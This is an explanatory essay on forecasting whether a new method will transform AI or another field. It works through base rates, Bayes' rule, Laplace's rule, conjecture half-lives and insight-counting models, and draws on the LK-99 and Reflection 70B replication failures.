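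The 25% estimate is weak because it rests on a single event. One event in 3.5 years is compatible with a yearly chance from about 1.5% to 74% (a 90% interval). That range doesn't account for the threshold being chosen after everyone knew about reasoning models. Someone who had set the threshold at a two-year jump in advance would have counted no events.

### From the base rate to one method

Suppose people call 20 new AI methods transformative every year, any year-sized jump will come from one of them, and nothing yet distinguishes them. These assumptions are only for illustration. Split evenly among the 20 methods, the 25% chance becomes a starting chance of 1.25% for each.

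Now suppose one of them passes a test that 80% of the methods that cause a jump would pass, and only 8% of the others. The result is ten times likelier if the claim is true. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if true / chance of the evidence if false)

The odds before the test are 1.25 to 98.75, or 0.0127. Multiplying by ten gives 0.127, or a probability of about 11%. Equivalently, out of 1,600 methods, 20 cause a jump and 1,580 don't. Of the 20, 16 pass the test, and so do about 126 of the 1,580. So 16 of the 142 methods that pass, or about 11%, cause a jump.

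Both inputs are guesses, and changing them moves the answer a long way.

| Methods called transformative each year | Starting chance of each | After evidence 3 times likelier if true | 10 times likelier | 100 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 14% | 34% | 84% |
| 20 | 1.25% | 4% | 11% | 56% |
| 100 | 0.25% | 0.7% | 2.4% | 20% |

When people make bold claims about more methods, each claim deserves less belief on the same evidence. Replacing the shared 25% with the ends of its range, 1.5% and 74%, changes the 11% to less than 1% or about 28%. For a century-sized jump, 20 methods sharing 0.1% would start at 0.005% each, and even evidence a thousand times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false would raise the probability for one method only to about 5%.

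A jump could also come from a method nobody singled out. The transformer began as a way to translate text and might not have made a list of candidate methods in 2017. If half of all jumps come from outside the list, every starting chance in the table should be half as large. A forecaster can multiply the strengths of two pieces of evidence only if they are independent, and two papers from one team using the same code are not.

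### Events that have never happened

Some claims concern an event with no precedent, such as a robot that can do any household chore. Forecasters often turn to Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that the next trial succeeds after S successes in T trials:

chance = (S + 1) / (T + 2)

If robots have failed a yearly test eight times running, the rule gives them a 1 in 10 chance next year.

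The answer depends on what counts as a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. Treating the decade as one trial gives a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade, while treating it as ten yearly trials gives 48%. Nothing about the earthquakes has changed. They recommend a formula that gives the same answer in any unit of time. After T years without the event, the chance that it happens in the next t years is:

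chance = t / (T + t)

If the event has happened S times in a period chosen in advance, the chance becomes 1 − (1 + t/T)^−(S + 1). If the period starts at the first recorded event, the exponent is −S, because that period is certain to contain that event.

For year-sized jumps in AI, these formulas give a 40% chance for next year if the forecaster counts one jump in 3.5 years, and 33% if the count starts from that jump, about two years ago. With a slightly higher threshold, there would be no jumps to count and the chance would be 22%. The first two estimates are above the simple 25% and the third is close to it, but the formulas include a success that nobody has observed, which has a large effect when the record is this short.

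Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies the same reasoning to the argument that human-level AI must be far away because language models can't lead to it. The transformer is nine years old, so the next idea of that importance has a 50% chance of arriving within nine years and a 25% chance within three. An idea as big as modern deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, has a 25% chance of arriving within about five years. The need for a new idea is therefore a poor reason to expect a delay of many decades.

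The calculation is only as reliable as the choice of landmark. The post's list of discoveries ends in 2024 with models that write out their reasoning, and starting from that one gives a 25% chance within eight months. A forecaster has to decide how big an idea the claim requires before consulting the list.

The post's author thinks the rule may be too slow, because AI now has far more researchers and developers could train a new method at full scale immediately. Going from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, mostly because companies had to scale up. But he expects the leading labs to avoid risky alternatives as long as larger language models keep improving, which would delay the search for a new idea.

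Laplace's rule has a worse problem at the start of a record, when its estimates can be obviously too high. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* points out that it gives any new event a 50% chance in its first year. In 1950, just after a second country had acquired nuclear weapons, the rule would have put the chance of nuclear war within a year at 50%. In 2003, it would have given the same odds that the Gherkin, a new London skyscraper, would collapse within a year.

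The proposed remedy is to add a number M to the rule:

chance next year = 1 / (N + M + 2)

N is the number of years without the event, and M comes from similar cases, such as how often great powers have gone to war. If M is 50, ten years without the event give a 1.6% chance, compared with 8.3% under the original rule. Someone still has to choose when the count begins, and the author suggests averaging over several plausible dates.

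One reader objected that technology improves, so an invention should become more likely over time, not less. In his report for Open Philanthropy on the arrival of general AI, Tom Davidson partly addresses this by counting researchers and computing power as well as years, so a field that doubles its workforce gets through its trials faster.

### How long known problems stay open

When researchers can state the problem that an insight would solve, they can use the history of similar problems to get a base rate. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how AI Impacts did this for mathematics. The group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when each was posed and settled, and updated the list in 2020.

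Averaging only the solved conjectures would make the typical wait for a solution look too short, so they used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. An open conjecture counts for as long as it has been open and then leaves the calculation. Suppose one of ten conjectures is solved at the age of 20, leaving 90% open. Two others are still open but younger than 50, so they drop out. If one of the remaining seven is solved at 50, the estimated share still open is 90% × 6/7, or 77%.

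The real data closely followed a curve with a half-life of 117 years:

share still open after t years = 0.5^(t/117)

Any one conjecture therefore has about a 0.6% chance of being resolved each year, or 6% each decade. On this curve, a conjecture that has been open for two centuries is as likely to be resolved next year as a new one, whereas under Laplace's rule the chance shrinks the longer a conjecture stays open.

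The chance of a transformation depends more on which solutions the field needs than on the exact half-life. If solving any one of 20 such problems would transform the field, the chance is about 11% a year. If the field needs three particular solutions, the chance of having all three within a decade is about 1 in 5,000, assuming the problems are unrelated.

The list includes only conjectures that people remember. Bergal notes that an old conjecture may be more likely to be remembered if somebody solved it, which would make the typical wait look too short. Very hard problems may also be more famous, which would make the wait look too long. A missing method in AI may also be unlike a conjecture, because people may not know how to state what is missing.

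The data also end before AI became useful in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the change to the summer of 2025 and reports that AI models later solved over half the problems in First Proof, a test it likens to finishing graduate school. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. The old rate of 0.6% a year is now probably too low for problems that AI can attempt. If the rate rose tenfold, the half-life would fall to about 12 years. But we can't tell how much the rate has risen from a few famous successes without a count of the problems on which AI failed.

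### Counting the insights still missing

The Median Group, a research organisation, tried to forecast general AI by estimating how many insights it still needs. The model has two parts. It fits a straight line to the number of important discoveries since 1945, counting those at least as significant as the LSTM, the network that transformers replaced. It then combines this rate with a range of guesses about what fraction of the necessary discoveries people have already made. For a single guess, the calculation is:

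years left = (n / f − n) / r

Here n is the number of insights found so far, f is the fraction of the total they represent, and r is the number found each year. Suppose researchers have found 60 insights and find 0.75 more each year. If those 60 are 80% of the total, 15 remain and finding them will take 20 years. If they are half the total, finding the rest will take 80 years, and if they are a tenth, 720 years.

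Nobody knows f, so the model can use a Pareto distribution, which allows for a small chance that the total is enormous:

chance that k more insights are enough = 1 − (n / (n + k))^a

When a is 1, this becomes k / (n + k), which is Sevilla and Erdil's formula with insights in place of years. The model therefore has the same basic weakness as Laplace's rule, which is that its estimate of how much remains is based on how much has already happened.

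Epoch AI reports that the model gives a 4% chance of general AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median date after the year 3000. Its staff had very little trust in the model, giving it 3% of the weight in an average of five models, compared with 50% for one based on how much computation the brain uses. They also doubted the straight line, since researchers may already have made the easiest discoveries, or a growing field may make new ones faster.

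Treating insights as equal is a bigger problem when the question is whether one of them will transform a field. The transformer accounted for 72% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. A forecaster in 2017 who counted it as one discovery among sixty would have learned almost nothing about what followed. A count made today will also miss recent ideas whose importance isn't yet clear.

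### LK-99 and independent replication

Independent replication deserves a lot of weight because it tests for fraud, faulty equipment, wishful thinking and bugs all at once. For example, replication attempts quickly overturned the claim that LK-99 was a superconductor.

In July 2023 Sukbae Lee, Ji-Hoon Kim and colleagues in South Korea announced that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, carried electricity without resistance at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to about 400 kelvin, or 127°C. The record at ordinary pressure had barely risen since 1993, when it was a little above 130 kelvin. At the average pace from 1911 to 1993, about 1.5 degrees a year, the extra 270 degrees would have taken about 175 years. Thirty of those years had passed by 2023, so the claim amounted to a jump of roughly 145 years.

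The team had striking evidence. The material's resistance fell sharply at one temperature, and a sample partly floated above a magnet. Videos of floating fragments spread online. Sinéad Griffin, a physicist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, published a simulation showing features that also occur in some superconductors. Many people took it as confirmation, although she said it wasn't.

The recipe needed only common ingredients and a furnace, so laboratories around the world tried it. Within a few weeks, several had made the material and found no superconductivity. These failures weren't conclusive on their own, because a real superconductor might be hard to make from a vague recipe. The claim lost its support when researchers found other explanations for the original observations. A group at the Institute of Physics in Beijing showed that the resistance of copper sulphide, which the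 recipe also produced, drops sharply at about the same temperature. Others found that ordinary magnetism could account for the partial floating. A team at the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart then grew pure crystals of LK-99 and found they were insulators.

A rough calculation would have justified doubt from the first day. Since 1911, superconductors had made one jump equal to about a century of progress at the earlier rate, which suggests about a 1% chance of such a jump each year. If ten groups a year claim a room-temperature superconductor (an invented number), each claim has about a 0.1% chance of being true. If the falling resistance and the floating sample were ten times as likely with a real superconductor as without one, that chance rises to about 1%. If each laboratory had an even chance of reproducing a real superconductor, three independent failures would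 bring it back to about 0.1%.

The ceramic superconductors of 1986 also conflicted with what physicists expected, so surprise alone is not a reason to reject a claim. But laboratories in Tokyo, Houston and elsewhere confirmed the first of these materials within months, and the much better material of 1987 came from that follow-up work.

Publication in a good journal is a weaker test. *Nature* published another claim of superconductivity near room temperature, by Ranga Dias and colleagues, in March 2023 and retracted it that November.

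Language models can be even quicker to check if the developer releases them. In September 2024 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer announced Reflection 70B, a model supposedly trained to correct its own mistakes, and reported scores that rivalled those of the best closed models. Within days, outsiders who ran the released version got much lower scores. When a company keeps its model private, a forecaster may have only the company's own figures and should give them less weight.

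### Other evidence about the method

If a new method's advantage over the older one grows with scale, as the transformer's did, a forecaster should consider the claim more likely, because the most capable models use far more computing power than most experiments. Results at two amounts of training compute can't show whether the advantage is growing steadily, so the forecaster should look for results at three or more, spread over at least a hundredfold range, and check that the researchers tuned the older method as carefully as the new one at each.

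An underlying trend may also be close to a threshold, as aircraft were before they could cross the Atlantic. A forecaster can estimate when it will get there:

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(level needed / current level)

Suppose a household robot works for five minutes between failures, and buyers want eight hours. It needs a 96-fold improvement, or about 6.6 doublings. If reliability doubles every six months, sales could take off in a little over three years. This trend makes a jump in sales more likely, but any new method announced that year deserves less credit for the jump, because the robot would have reached eight hours anyway.

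The forecast that an insight will transform a field should also be higher if the field's answers can be checked, because a promising method is then more likely to keep improving after its first result, and outsiders can easily verify that result. However, developers can train on problems very similar to the test, so a high score is stronger evidence when the problems were written after training ended.

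Testing a system on tasks its developers didn't train it to do helps distinguish a better general method from extra practice at one kind of problem. The results are most convincing when the developers name the untargeted domains before training and publish every result, including failures.

### Whether the gain will spread

The chance that a method transforms its own field is an upper limit on the chance that it transforms that field and another one:

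chance of both = chance of a jump in the first domain × chance that it spreads, if it happens

Suppose a new method in mathematics has the worked example's 11% chance of transforming its field. If it does, a forecaster might give its gains a 70% chance of spreading to programming and a 15% chance of spreading to nursing. The chance of transforming both mathematics and programming would then be about 8%, and the chance of transforming both mathematics and nursing would be less than 2%. The 70% and 15% are invented, but ranking programming above nursing fits the experiments by Huan and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, in which training on mathematics helped with code much more than with medicine.

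The expected gain should also differ between domains. If the method puts mathematics two years ahead of its trend, it might put nursing only two months ahead, which would count as spread but not as a transformation. The forecaster therefore needs a separate measure, threshold and date for nursing, and can't substitute a jump on a general AI index.
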